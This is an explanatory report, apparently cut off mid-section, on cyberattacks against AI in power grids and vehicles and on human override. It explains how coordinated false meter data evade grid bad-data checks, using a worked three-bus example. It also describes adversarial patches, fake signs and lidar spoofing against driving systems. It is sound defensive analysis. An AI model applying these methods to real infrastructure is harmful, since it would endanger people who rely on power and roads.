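# Cybersecurity of AI in Transport and Energy Infrastructure, and the Case for Human Override

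## How AI is built into grids, vehicles and railways, and what intervening means

Electricity grids, road vehicles and railways all depend on operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment such as breakers, valves, signals and brakes. A fault in OT can directly disrupt physical services, unlike a fault in office information technology. For example, a corrupted command to a circuit breaker can cut off a town's electricity. Engineers have automated this equipment for decades, mostly with fixed rules that people wrote and others can read. More recently, operators have added artificial intelligence, chiefly machine learning, in which a program derives its own rules from data. Even the program's developers often cannot explain why an input led to a particular output.

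Adding AI to grids, vehicles and railways lets attackers tamper with a model's training data and inputs, as well as with equipment and commands. The people in charge may also see the equipment mainly through the AI, or fall out of practice at the work it has taken over. A common response is to require that a human be able to intervene. How much protection this gives depends on what the AI controls, how quickly it acts, and what the equipment does after the human intervenes.

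### From sensor to actuator

A control loop is a repeating cycle in which sensors measure a physical process, a controller selects a response, and actuators carry it out. In a substation, where high-voltage lines meet and transformers change the voltage, two such loops run at once. The inner loop protects the equipment. Instrument transformers scale down a line's current and voltage to signals that electronics can read, and a protective relay, a small dedicated computer, compares those signals with limits set by an engineer. If a fallen tree drives the current over the limit, the relay signals a circuit breaker to open and disconnect the line. This takes around a tenth of a second, which is too fast for a person to take part.

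The outer loop runs through a control centre. A communications device in the substation sends measurements and breaker positions to the centre, where software combines readings from across the network to estimate the network's state, rejects inconsistent readings, and displays the result. An operator or a program then sends a command back to the equipment to switch a line or change a power station's output. This loop takes from seconds to hours, and it is the only one of the two in which a human can intervene.

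Most of the AI sits in the outer loop too. It forecasts demand, flags odd readings, recommends switching actions and in a few places issues the command itself. In the inner loop the relay still generally runs fixed logic, though a model may monitor the same signals for signs of a failing transformer. Attackers can target either loop by falsifying a measurement at the sensor or on its way to the control room, changing the relay's settings, forging a command to the breaker, or taking over the workstation from which an operator sends genuine commands. If the system uses a learned model, they can also tamper with its training data or its supplier's updates. A false measurement is a particular problem because it can reach both the model and the operator, so an operator who checks the AI's advice against the screen may be relying on the same false data.

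In a driverless car, learned models are part of the fast control loop, whereas in the substation they mostly operate outside it. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) scan the road many times a second. Trained neural networks identify vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights and estimate where the moving ones will go. Planning software then chooses a path and a speed, and a controller converts them into steering and braking commands. The car moves, and the next scan records the effect.

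An attacker need not break into any computer to mislead a vehicle's AI, because an altered road sign or a false signal aimed at a sensor reaches the AI in the same way as real surroundings. Attackers can also use satellite positioning, digital maps, software updates and the link for remote assistance. In remote assistance, a person elsewhere sends guidance to the vehicle, which still controls its own steering and braking.

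### The layers of an industrial control system

Engineers use the Purdue model to describe industrial control systems as a stack of layers. Barriers between the layers are supposed to keep an intruder who gets into the office email from reaching a circuit breaker. In December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), jointly published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which sorts uses of AI according to this model.

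| Layer | What it contains | AI uses that CISA lists |
|---|---|---|
| Field devices (level 0) | Sensors and actuators | None in the devices themselves; they supply data for training models and spotting deviations |
| Local controllers (level 1) | Programmable controllers, remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models for detecting anomalies, balancing load or holding a known safe state |
| Local supervisory systems (level 2) | Operators' screens and the software behind them | Models that detect early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
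| Site-wide supervisory systems (level 3) | Oversight of a whole site, archives of past readings | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| Business network (levels 4 and 5) | Office and corporate systems | Language models and AI agents for workflow, analysis of data for threats |

Predictive models, which turn sensor data into a forecast or a classification, are typical of levels 0 to 3. Large language models, which generate text, typically stay on the business network and may work on data exported from equipment at the lower levels. Nearly every entry in the table is an alert, a forecast or a piece of advice. Models come close to controlling equipment directly only at the local controllers, and the agencies urge owners to limit active control by AI that has no human in the loop. However, the table mixes established and potential uses, and at least one national grid operator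 has gone beyond the advisory role the table gives supervisory AI.

### What the AI does in 2026

Utilities ordinarily use AI for tasks far removed from operating the grid's breakers. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports that they use it to forecast demand and to decide which equipment to maintain first. Inconsistent outputs, and outputs that nobody can audit, limit more ambitious uses. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why.

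GridOptions is a control-room tool at TenneT, which runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands and much of Germany. It predicts which lines will be overloaded in the next 24 hours and recommends ways to relieve them, such as reconfiguring a substation. *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) describes the tool as showing evidence for and against several options, so that operators neither follow a single answer blindly nor ignore it. Operators decide which option to use and have the switching done, but they cannot yet give the tool new constraints and have it revise the options.

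The California Independent System Operator, which also coordinates reliability for much of the western United States, uses language-model agents to review requests to take power stations and lines out of service. It receives more than 700 new requests a day. Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* reports that each night the agents work through over 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes, and that human reviewers keep final authority. Khuhro is an executive at OATI, the company that built the system, and gives no error rate. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan's *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* had presented the project on the grid operator's behalf as a pilot whose benefits depended on the prototype meeting its targets. The agents do not operate breakers, but they influence what reviewers look at, and a wrongly approved outage can leave the grid without a line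 when it needs one.

Switzerland's national grid operator, Swissgrid, uses AI to activate reserve power without human approval. Generation and consumption must match at every moment to hold the grid's frequency at 50 hertz, and when they don't, Swissgrid uses this reserve, called control energy, which it buys at short notice. Swissgrid (2026) reports that a tool that once advised operators on these purchases became an "autopilot" between January and May 2025. Operators had been sceptical of the advisory version and hardly used it, partly because it took so much time, and at one point the company brought in interns to increase its use. The software now forecasts the need, picks the cheapest offers and activates them, while operators regularly check the results.

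Swissgrid's *Optimizer Autopilot* adds that the system draws first on what the European market calls *manual* frequency restoration reserve and saves automatic reserve for critical situations. A program therefore now triggers a reserve whose name implies that a person does so. The program's power is limited, since Swissgrid describes it as choosing among reserves, not rerouting the grid. The company has not published how many mistakes the program has made.

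AI has the most direct control on roads. The mildest case is intelligent speed assistance, which European Union law has required in all new cars since July 2024. The car gets the speed limit from a map or from a camera that reads road signs, and warns a driver who exceeds it. Automatic emergency braking, required by the same law, goes further and applies the brakes when a driver fails to react. In driverless taxis, AI does all of the driving. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, opened such a service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and has since expanded to other American cities.

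Railways use AI mostly to monitor and advise. Driverless trains do not necessarily depend on it, as Xataka's *Los metros llevan décadas automatizando la conducción* points out. Conventional automation can drive a train on a closed track, and Paris opened a driverless metro line in 1998. 安 (2026), in *人工智能+铁路应用场景，国家铁路局有新动作*, reports a Chinese rail official's figures for a system that searches video and radar along high-speed lines for people and objects on the track: 56,000 cameras, and nearly 310,000 valid alarms handled by April 2026. The alarm figure leaves out false alarms and missed intruders, which are needed to judge the system. *Qinghai-Xizang Railway enters third decade with AI safeguards and better passenger care* (Shan, 2026) reports that similar systems on the line to Lhasa detect flooded track and slope failures and warn staff.

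Deutsche Bahn's *KI in der Disposition für eine modernere Bahn* (2024) describes an assistant that advises German rail dispatchers, who decide which train waits for which. It relies mainly on mathematical optimisation and makes modest use of machine learning. Slides by Richta, who heads operations algorithms at the company's infrastructure arm, list a learned component, now in use, that selects speed profiles and improves performance by up to about 10 per cent. The railway left out another learned component, meant to decide whether two trains should swap order, after it brought no significant gain in tests. Anyone assessing such a system needs to know which parts are learned, because an attack on training data can corrupt only those parts.

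Trains with AI that can brake on its own have reached the demonstration stage. Boursorama's *En crise, le rail allemand veut se rajeunir à l'aide de l'IA* describes one that Deutsche Bahn showed at a fair in Berlin in September 2026. It can travel without a driver from a depot to a station at up to 40 km/h, detecting hazards and stopping on its own. A supplier working with the railway said much remained to be done on permits and rules before such technology could enter use. A Chinese metro train at the same fair came with larger claims, but Xataka found nothing in its documentation showing whether the AI itself controls acceleration or braking.

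### What it means to intervene

"Human in the loop" covers several arrangements that fail in different ways. Under prior approval, the AI's action takes effect only after a person accepts it. GridOptions works this way, so nothing happens if the TenneT operator is busy, distracted or unconvinced. Under supervision, as at Swissgrid, the AI acts on its own while a person watches and can step in. If that person is distracted, the AI's action stands. Switching a tool from advising to acting on its own can therefore reverse the effect of human inattention, even if the software's calculations stay much the same.

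A supervisor needs an override, a human action that replaces or cancels a command of the automated system. For example, a driver can override unwanted emergency braking by steering or accelerating. A stop function is cruder because it halts the AI or the equipment without choosing another action. The emergency button on a metro platform, for instance, stops the train without determining what should happen to the passengers inside. Remote assistance to a driverless car is not an override as long as the vehicle still controls steering and braking, although from outside it can look like a person is driving.

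When the AI is switched off, its work passes to a fallback, which is either simpler automation or manual operation. For example, when dirt blocks the camera behind a car's automatic braking, the car disables the feature, lights a warning and relies on the driver to brake. This works because the driver was already doing the routine braking. A driverless taxi with nobody in the front seat has no such fallback. A control room may have a written procedure for activating reserves by hand, but staff who have not done so for years may be unable to carry it out.

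Time limits all of these arrangements. From sessions in TenneT's control room, Koster and colleagues found that time pressure on operators rises as uncertainty falls. A day ahead, operators have hours to think but do not know which forecast will come true. When a line fails, they know exactly what is wrong but must act at once, and the researchers' proposed interaction for that situation gives the AI less than five minutes to calculate. Human authority over the system is therefore hardest to exercise when the facts are clearest, and an attacker who can choose when to strike will presumably do so then.

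### When stopping is safe

Both a stop function and an override depend on the equipment having a safe state, a condition in which it can remain without causing harm. For a car, this is usually easy to identify. The car pulls over, stops and switches on its hazard lights. But a car that stops on a level crossing or in the fast lane of a motorway is not in a safe state.

A power station that disconnects from the grid may protect its turbines and generator, but the grid loses its output. Frequency falls, other stations may disconnect to protect themselves, and each disconnection makes the next more likely. Such a sequence began in Britain on 9 August 2019, when lightning struck a transmission line, and an offshore wind farm and a gas-fired station lost output almost simultaneously. Automatic equipment cut off about a million customers to save the rest of the system. Each device had gone to its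 own safe state, but the failure spread from the grid to the railway. Protection software shut down some electric trains in response to the low frequency, and they stood on the line with passengers aboard until technicians reached them.

A sudden drop in demand from large consumers also upsets the grid's balance. DIMAAG (2026), which sells power equipment to data centres and so has an interest in the matter, describes a Texas grid rule, in force since August 2026, that requires large computing sites to stay connected during specified disturbances.

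A legal duty to provide a stop button could therefore protect people in a car but endanger people who depend on a grid. Attackers have already caused loss of view, in which operators can no longer see the true state of the process, and loss of control, in which they can no longer command it. A working override is also a powerful command that an intruder might send. Under what conditions does the ability to intervene reduce harm?

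## False measurements that mislead AI in the electricity grid

A person who intervenes in a grid needs accurate information about it, but false meter readings can mislead both that person and the AI. The false readings must agree with one another to go unnoticed, because the control room's software rejects inconsistent ones.

### How a control room estimates the state of the grid

A high-voltage grid consists of nodes, called buses, joined by lines. The voltage at each bus rises and falls in a regular cycle, and the buses are slightly out of step with one another. A bus's voltage angle measures how far ahead or behind it is. Power flows along a line from the bus that is ahead to the one that is behind, roughly in proportion to the difference in their angles. Operators who know all the angles can therefore calculate the flow on every line, even a line without a working meter, and predict what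 will happen if a line fails.

Most meters measure power and not angles, and every meter has some error. State estimation is the calculation that works back from the readings to the angles. In a simplified version, which engineers call the DC model, the relation is

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of m readings, x is the list of n unknown angles, and e is the list of meter errors. H is a matrix, a table of numbers that depends on which lines are in service and on their electrical properties. Because there are more readings than unknowns, usually no set of angles fits them all exactly. The software therefore calculates the least-squares estimate x̂, the set of angles that minimizes the sum of the squared differences between the actual and predicted readings. If all meters are equally accurate, x̂ = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀz. Otherwise, the software gives more weight to readings from the more accurate meters.

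The differences that remain, z − Hx̂, are the residual. When a meter breaks, its reading usually no longer fits those of its neighbours, and the residual grows. The software calculates the residual's size, ‖z − Hx̂‖, the square root of the sum of the squared differences, and flags bad data if this exceeds a threshold τ. A lower threshold catches smaller errors but also causes more false alarms from ordinary noise, so engineers choose τ according to how many they will accept. After an alarm, the software typically discards the reading that fits worst and estimates again.

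### False data that pass the residual test

The residual test catches readings that disagree with one another. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that an attacker can avoid it by making the false readings agree, and Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) developed the argument in a longer journal version. Suppose the attacker adds a list of false amounts, a, to the readings. If a = Hc for some list of angle changes c, the meters show what they would have shown if the angles had really changed by c. The estimate becomes x̂ + c, and the new residual is

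(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

This is the same residual as before the attack, whatever the size of c. In this model, the attacker can therefore introduce an error of any size, and lowering τ does not help.

A grid with three buses and three identical lines shows how this works. Bus 1 is the reference, with an angle of zero, so only the angles at buses 2 and 3 are unknown. Each line has one meter, and the rows of H are (−1, 0) for the line from bus 1 to bus 2, (0, −1) for 1 to 3, and (1, −1) for 2 to 3. The readings are consistent if the flow from 1 to 2 plus the flow from 2 to 3 equals the flow from 1 to 3. Suppose the true angles are −0.2 and −0.3 and the meters are perfect. An attacker who chooses c = (0.1, 0) has to add Hc = (−0.1, 0, 0.1) to the readings.

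| Readings | Line 1–2 | Line 1–3 | Line 2–3 | Estimated angles | Size of residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.2, −0.3 | 0 |
| Two meters falsified together | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.1, −0.3 | 0 |
| First meter falsified alone | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.133, −0.267 | 0.058 |

With a threshold of 0.03, the software raises an alarm only when the attacker changes the first meter alone. When the attacker changes two meters together, operators see half the true flow on one line and twice the true flow on another, and the test detects no error. Noise in real meters would produce some residual, but the coordinated false data would not change it.

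Attackers can also exploit the threshold's tolerance for noise. In the example, someone who controls only the first meter could still shift its reading by about 0.05 without triggering an alarm. Liu and colleagues call this the generalised form of the attack, and found in simulation that it had greater effects on large grids than on small ones.

Researchers commonly test such attacks on model grids published under the name of the IEEE, the engineers' professional body. On the model with 300 buses and 1,122 meters, Liu and colleagues found that an attacker needed to falsify only 10 meters in most cases to put a chosen error into one chosen bus's angle. So few are needed because a bus's angle affects only the flows on its own lines, and so only the meters on those lines and at the buses they connect.

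Calculating the false data is not much of an obstacle either, since an ordinary computer took about a tenth of a second to find false data that altered no more than four meters. Obtaining H is harder, because it changes whenever a line fails or goes out for maintenance, and normally only the control centre knows it in full. The attacker must also reach the meters, many of which are inside guarded substations, or alter the readings before the estimation software uses them. False data calculated from the DC model may also have less effect on a large grid, because real grids follow nonlinear equations that the model only approximates.

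### Fooling a learned detector as well

Researchers have tried to close this gap with neural networks that learn the usual patterns in a grid's measurements and flag departures from them. Such a detector might flag a doubling of a town's consumption at three in the morning, even if all the readings are consistent with one another. But neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to make a trained model give a wrong output. According to *Towards Adversarial-Resilient Deep Neural Networks for False Data Injection Attack Detection* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2021), Szegedy and colleagues discovered this weakness in 2013. By 2018 other researchers had shown it in models for power systems.

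The early attacks on grid models borrowed their methods from image recognition. No physical law connects one pixel to the next, so an attacker can change all of them slightly and the picture still looks normal. Grid readings depend on one another, which gives the attacker less freedom. The 300-bus model has 1,122 readings but only about 300 unknown angles, so the readings can change in only about 300 independent ways without adding to the residual, and a change that ignores the physics will almost certainly add to it.

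*Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues, 2026), a draft by a task force of power engineers, compares the same simple attack on an image classifier and on a neural network that detects attacks on a grid. As the changes to the image grew, the attack soon succeeded, while the picture hardly looked different. On the grid, larger changes steadily increased the residual while the success rate stayed low, so the ordinary residual test would have caught the false data before they reliably fooled the neural network.

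An attacker can get round this by starting with false data of the form Hc and making only further changes that are consistent with the grid's physics. Those changes must still mislead the control room about a particular line or bus. Zografopoulos and colleagues report that attacks which fool the detector more often generally distort the intended error more, so an attacker gives up some of the intended effect for better concealment.

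The danger from false measurements depends on what the attacker knows. *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor, 2025) mainly considers an attacker who has full knowledge of a neural detector and builds false data that pass both the detector and the residual test. This worst case is useful for testing defences, but few outsiders would know so much.

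*Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (2026) tests an attacker with limited knowledge of the grid against ten learned detectors and conventional bad-data tests, and measures the damage with the full nonlinear equations. The attack averaged 18.69 per cent on a score that combines concealment with effect, while the best competing attack reached 5.61 per cent. The score is not the share of attacks that succeed, but the result suggests that the trade-off between concealment and effect protects grids less than earlier attacks implied, and that an attacker does not need the DC model's simplifications.

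*HKD-ACPA* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack on model grids of 30 and 118 buses. The attacker had only local measurements and a record of the detector's past outputs, but in eight of ten comparisons the attack outperformed others that could query the detector repeatedly. It aimed to cause both missed detections and false alarms. False alarms could send repair crews to intact lines while a damaged one went unnoticed.

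### AI that forecasts and AI that controls

Forecasting models lack some of the protection that physics gives to state estimation. Tomorrow's demand depends on weather, prices and habits, and no equation comparable to z = Hx + e ties a false temperature forecast to the other inputs. Zografopoulos and colleagues list badly scheduled power stations and badly planned reserves among the likely results of an attack on a forecasting model. They also point out that underestimating a shortage is worse than overestimating one, because it can leave the grid without enough reserves, while overestimating mostly wastes money. If software also acts on the forecast, as Swissgrid's autopilot does, the mistake takes effect without anyone's approval.

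False readings can directly cause an AI controller to issue wrong commands. Most of the controllers that researchers have attacked use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest score. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (Chung and Zhang, 2026) tests one such controller on a 123-bus model of a local distribution network with 20 solar installations. Once an hour, the controller adjusts inverters, transformers, batteries and other equipment to keep voltages within 5 per cent of their normal value. The simulated attacker knew everything about the controller and could shift each voltage reading by up to 10 per cent of the normal value. Over 50 simulated days, voltage violations rose from 650 without an attack to 3,000 under a simple attack and 5,437 under a more refined one.

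The refined attack did more damage with smaller changes. It pushed 44 per cent of the falsified readings to the maximum allowed, compared with 92 per cent for the simple attack. A cap on the size of suspicious changes is therefore a poor guide to the harm they can do. The controller's score was also misleading. It fell further under the simple attack, even though the refined attack caused many more violations, so an operator who watched only the score would have thought the simple attack was worse.

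In *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025) tested a controller that prevents overloaded lines on a 14-bus grid model. Their attacker could see the controller's inputs and outputs but not its internal workings. When they introduced random errors, or had an attacking program make small calculated changes at every step, the controller's score and the time before the grid failed mostly stayed above 90 per cent of normal. They then used reinforcement learning to train another attacking program that chose when and what to attack. Both measures fell below 30 per cent of normal, and a grid that would otherwise have run for 1,000 steps failed before step 300.

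The learned attacker changed only about 53 of every 1,000 decisions. Random errors changed up to 34 and had far less effect, so the timing and choice of changes seem to matter more than their number. The controller could sometimes recover. In one run the grid returned to its undisturbed state about 20 steps after the first large deviation, but after a smaller one it needed about 200 steps to get close to that state. The simulated operator reviews the grid every five minutes, so 200 steps is nearly 17 hours.

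### What the simulations leave out

Neither controller experiment applied the residual test to its false readings. Chung and Zhang let the attacker change voltage readings without keeping them consistent with the rest of the grid, so a control room might have flagged many of them, although the check is weaker in distribution networks, which generally have fewer meters for their size than high-voltage grids. Tjhay and colleagues capped calculated changes at 10 per cent, a size that earlier work found state estimation could not detect. But their learned attacker could also replace a reading with zero or a very large number, which ordinary checks would probably catch. The fall to below 30 per cent may therefore overstate what an undetected attacker could do.

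Tjhay and colleagues also leave the human out of their simulation. They describe the controller as an assistant whose recommendations a dispatcher accepts or rejects, but in the experiment its actions take effect without review. The results show how badly the AI's advice can go wrong, but not how much of the bad advice a dispatcher would stop.

Grid2Op, the simulator they used, comes from RTE, the French high-voltage grid operator. *RL2Grid* (2025) explains that RTE designed it to include limits on how much power lines can carry, how fast power stations can change output and how soon a disconnected line can return to service. But *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey with its own experiments on a 14-bus grid, concludes that a significant gap remains between such test cases and real grids. It also finds that learned controllers struggle in the adversarial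 settings available today.

Another simplification is the use of clean data. In *Machine-Learning Driven Load Shedding to Mitigate Instability Attacks in Power Grids*, Tackett, Francis and colleagues (2025) trained a model to advise which customers to disconnect during an attack. They warn that their rule for labelling training examples would probably fail on noisy data. They also assume that the defender can still operate most of the breakers, which an attacker inside the control system might prevent. The published numbers are therefore better for comparing attacks and defences than for estimating how often an attack on a national grid would succeed.

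### Defences and their limits

Operators can protect meters with locks, encryption and authentication, which proves that a reading came from the right device unaltered. In the DC model, protection rules out perfectly hidden false data only if the protected meters alone are enough to determine every angle. That takes at least as many protected meters as there are unknown angles. In the three-bus example, the minimum is two of the three meters, and an attacker who controls the third can still add errors too small to exceed the threshold. In the 300-bus model, the minimum is about 300 of the 1,122 meters, and they have to be the right ones. Protecting fewer meters makes the attack harder, but some false data will still pass.

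Redundant sensors offer limited protection. The 300-bus model already has almost four readings for every unknown angle, yet falsifying 10 meters is still enough for an attack in most cases. An extra meter helps if the attacker cannot falsify it, for example because it sends its readings over a separate, authenticated link. If it shares a link that the attacker already controls, the attacker can adjust its readings too.

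Engineers can also train a model on adversarial inputs to help it cope with them. When Chung and Zhang trained their voltage controller on the refined attack, violations fell to zero under both attacks. A controller trained on the simple attack also had none under that attack, but 257 under the refined one. Neither controller was tested on attacks larger than the maximum size used in training. Zografopoulos and colleagues doubt that training a model once is enough, because a grid runs continuously, which gives an attacker time to study the defence and adapt.

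They favour moving target defence, in which the operator changes the grid or the detector so that the attacker's knowledge goes out of date. For instance, an operator might use equipment on a line to alter its reactance, which determines how much power the line carries for a given difference in angle. This changes H, so false data calculated from the old H no longer fit.

Small changes to the grid may not be enough to expose false data. Suppose the operator in the three-bus example adjusts the line from bus 2 to bus 3 so that it carries 20 per cent more power for the same difference in angle. The old false data (−0.1, 0, 0.1) now add a residual of about 0.010, still below the threshold of 0.03. If the line carries twice as much power, the residual is about 0.033, which triggers the alarm. But changes that large also redirect power and can make the grid more expensive to run. Chen and colleagues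 therefore combine smaller physical changes with several different neural detectors that decide by majority vote, since false data made to fool one detector often fail against another. If the operator makes changes too rarely, an attacker who can relearn the grid from recent measurements may still avoid detection.

Zografopoulos and colleagues describe forecasting systems that score how unusual their inputs look. When the score is high, the systems prompt an operator to review the forecast or switch to a simpler model. The operator then needs some way to tell whether the inputs are false.

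### When the operator and the AI read the same false data

Operators base their decisions on the same state estimate as the AI. Suppose that in the three-bus example the line from bus 1 to bus 2 and the line from bus 2 to bus 3 can each safely carry 0.15. The first line actually carries 0.2 and needs relief, while the second carries 0.1. The falsified estimate swaps these values, so the second line appears overloaded. An AI adviser that works from the estimate recommends relieving the wrong line. The operator sees the same false overload on the screen and approves.

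A more careful operator might first simulate the recommended action, but the simulation would start from the same false angles and support the same advice. A tool such as TenneT's GridOptions would also calculate its evidence for each option from the same false estimate. Meanwhile, the real overload continues. The relay on the overloaded line measures the current locally and may eventually disconnect the line, even though it seemed to the operator to have spare capacity.

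In the example, the true readings show bus 2 receiving 0.2 and passing on 0.1, so it consumes 0.1. The false readings show it receiving 0.1 and passing on 0.2, so it must be generating power. An operator who knows that bus 2 is a town with no power station would realise that something was wrong. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that experienced operators may spot such anomalies. Real grids often have meters for what each bus consumes or generates, and a competent attacker would falsify those too. But the attacker can't change what the operator already knows about the town, or what a technician at the substation says over the telephone.

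The value of prior approval therefore depends on where the attacker alters the data. In the study by Tjhay and colleagues, the attacker changed only what the AI received, so a dispatcher with a true picture of the grid could reject bad advice. If the attacker changes the meters, or the readings before estimation, the dispatcher and the AI are likely to make the same mistake. An attacker who alters only the operator's screen could cause the operator to override an AI that is acting correctly.

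False readings can mislead the AI's supervisor too. To catch the error, the supervisor needs at least some information that reaches the control room by another route, such as readings from a few authenticated meters that bypass the shared software. Switching off the AI doesn't solve the problem, because operators who take over by hand will start from the same false readings.

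## Physical and digital deception of AI in vehicles and traffic control

Unlike a grid operator, a driver can check the automated system against their own view of the road. If an attacker's laser removes a pedestrian from a car's sensor data, the driver can still see the pedestrian through the windscreen. A driverless taxi has no driver to make this check, and a remote assistant sees the road largely through the car's own cameras. A person's ability to correct an error also depends on how quickly the car acts on it.

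### How a driving system turns sensor data into a path

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 papers on sensor attacks against cars, ground robots and drones, and on defences against such attacks. The driving software they describe recognises objects, tracks each one from scan to scan, and plans a path. A separate stage, localisation, estimates where the car is from satellite positioning, motion sensors and a comparison of the surroundings with a detailed map.

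Each sensor has its own physical weakness. A camera records light, so a sticker, a projected image or a strong lamp can alter what reaches the model. Lidar calculates distance from the time a laser pulse takes to return, so a return after 0.2 microseconds indicates an object 30 metres away. An attacker who shines another laser at the sensor can add false returns or drown out real ones. Radar uses radio waves, which an attacker can imitate or jam. Satellite positioning relies on faint signals from space, and a stronger counterfeit signal can gradually shift the estimated position away from the true one.

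A false reading from one sensor does not necessarily change how the car drives. Driving software usually combines data from several sensors, so a camera may still detect a car that is missing from the lidar data. Tracking software can keep track of an object that disappears for a moment, so an attacker must hide it in scan after scan. A false obstacle has to appear close to the car to cause hard braking, and close objects are the hardest to fake in lidar data because the sensor normally records them in dense detail. Zhang and colleagues found that, of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation, researchers had tested only 4 against a system that combines sensors.

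Researchers also tend to test simplified software. In one published attack, objects placed around a parked car made a model predict that the car would move, so the approaching vehicle braked hard. Zhang and colleagues point out that Apollo, the open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, does not predict paths for stationary objects, so this attack would probably fail against it.

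### The calculation behind an adversarial patch

An adversarial patch is an adversarial input in the form of a printed pattern. To hide a sign, the attacker looks for the pattern δ that makes this quantity as large as possible:

average over t of L( f( t(x + δ) ), y ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is a picture of the sign and t is one of many simulated views of it, varying in distance, angle and light level. The model is f, the correct answer is y, and the loss L measures how wrong the model's answer is. The bound ε limits how much the pattern may change the picture. For a sticker, the attacker usually limits the area instead and allows any colours inside it. A program calculates how small changes to the pattern would affect the average loss, adjusts the pattern to raise that loss, and repeats. To make the model report a particular false sign, the program instead lowers the loss for that false answer.

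Researchers call this averaging "expectation over transformation". Attackers need it because a printed pattern cannot change as the car approaches. But a patch can score well on average even if the model still reads the sign correctly at one distance in ten. The calculation also requires f, and manufacturers keep their models secret, so attackers usually design the patch on a public model and hope that it also works on the manufacturer's.

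### Road signs in the laboratory and on commercial cars

Early laboratory results suggested that hiding a road sign was fairly easy. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) compares three methods that other researchers published in 2018, 2019 and 2022. The reported success rates were 63.5, 60.5 and 98.8 per cent on the models the attackers used to design the patches, and 18.9, 46.1 and 89.8 per cent on other models.

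Wang and colleagues reproduced the three methods and tested them on four production cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. They drove at 5 mph past stop signs and speed limit signs in a rooftop car park on sunny afternoons. Of 30 combinations of sign, method, public model and car, 28 never hid the sign. The other two hid it in all three runs, both against the same car's stop-sign recognition.

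The researchers suggest that the cars' memory may be a major reason for the failures. They showed a sign to a stationary car for as little as one second, removed it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot where it had been. Three of the four cars still registered the sign. A patch meant to hide a sign from such a car must work whenever the camera could read the sign, whereas a fake sign has to work only once.

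If a car has ten independent chances to read a sign, a patch that hides the sign 90 per cent of the time will hide it all ten times in only 35 per cent of cases (0.9¹⁰). A fake sign that fools the car just 10 per cent of the time will succeed at least once in 65 per cent of cases (1 − 0.9¹⁰). When Wang and colleagues recalculated the success rates of earlier attacks to allow for memory, some rates of about 50 to 90 per cent fell to 6.6 per cent or less, even when the attacker knew the model.

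Memory cannot explain all the failed attacks on the commercial cars, though. The one car that does not remember signs resisted all six attacks the researchers tried on it, while the car that two attacks fooled does remember them. At least for the car without memory, the more likely explanation is that patches designed on public models did not work on the manufacturer's model.

Fake signs have worked better on commercial cars, which fits the memory argument. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, used an image generator to make patterns that look like logos or graffiti to people but register as traffic signs. The patterns fooled the sign recognition of two leading car brands in 97 per cent of tests. In a simulated driving system, they always caused an unnecessary emergency stop, which earlier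 attacks never did. A driver would not see why the car had stopped, because the pattern would look like an advertisement.

The harm from a fake sign depends on how the car responds. In a European car whose speed assistance relies on the camera, a false speed limit might only set off a warning that the driver can ignore. A car that adjusts its own speed might slow sharply in fast traffic.

### Lane markings and lidar

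An attack on lane markings can leave the driver too little time to intervene. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Takami Sato and others, in which patches on the road surface made automated lane centring steer a car out of its lane before a driver could react. It also cites evidence that an attack can make a detector miss objects more than 70 per cent of the time without affecting a complete driving system.

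Lidar attacks have come closest to realistic driving conditions. Until recently, physical demonstrations had reached speeds of at most 5 km/h and distances of at most 15 metres. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, presented in 2025) describes a roadside device that can aim at a moving car from 110 metres away. In tests on a private road, a car with a roof-mounted lidar drove towards a pedestrian standing two metres to the side of the lane. At 60 km/h, the attack hid the pedestrian from the detection software at least 96 per cent of the time until the car was 20 metres away.

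The braking distance at that speed is 20 metres, excluding reaction time. The car covers about 17 metres a second, so a driver who takes one second to realise that it is not braking has only 3 of those metres left to stop in. A driver who can see the pedestrian must therefore brake without waiting to be sure that the car will not brake itself.

Some newer lidars mark their pulses to recognise their own reflections. Manufacturers added this to stop lidars from interfering with one another, but it also hinders attackers. Sato and colleagues modified their attack and still hid the pedestrian from one such lidar every time at 60 km/h, as long as the car was at least 40 metres away. They report 50 per cent success between 20 and 30 metres, but the detector missed the pedestrian about half the time at that range even without an attack. This figure is therefore not evidence that the attack worked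 there.

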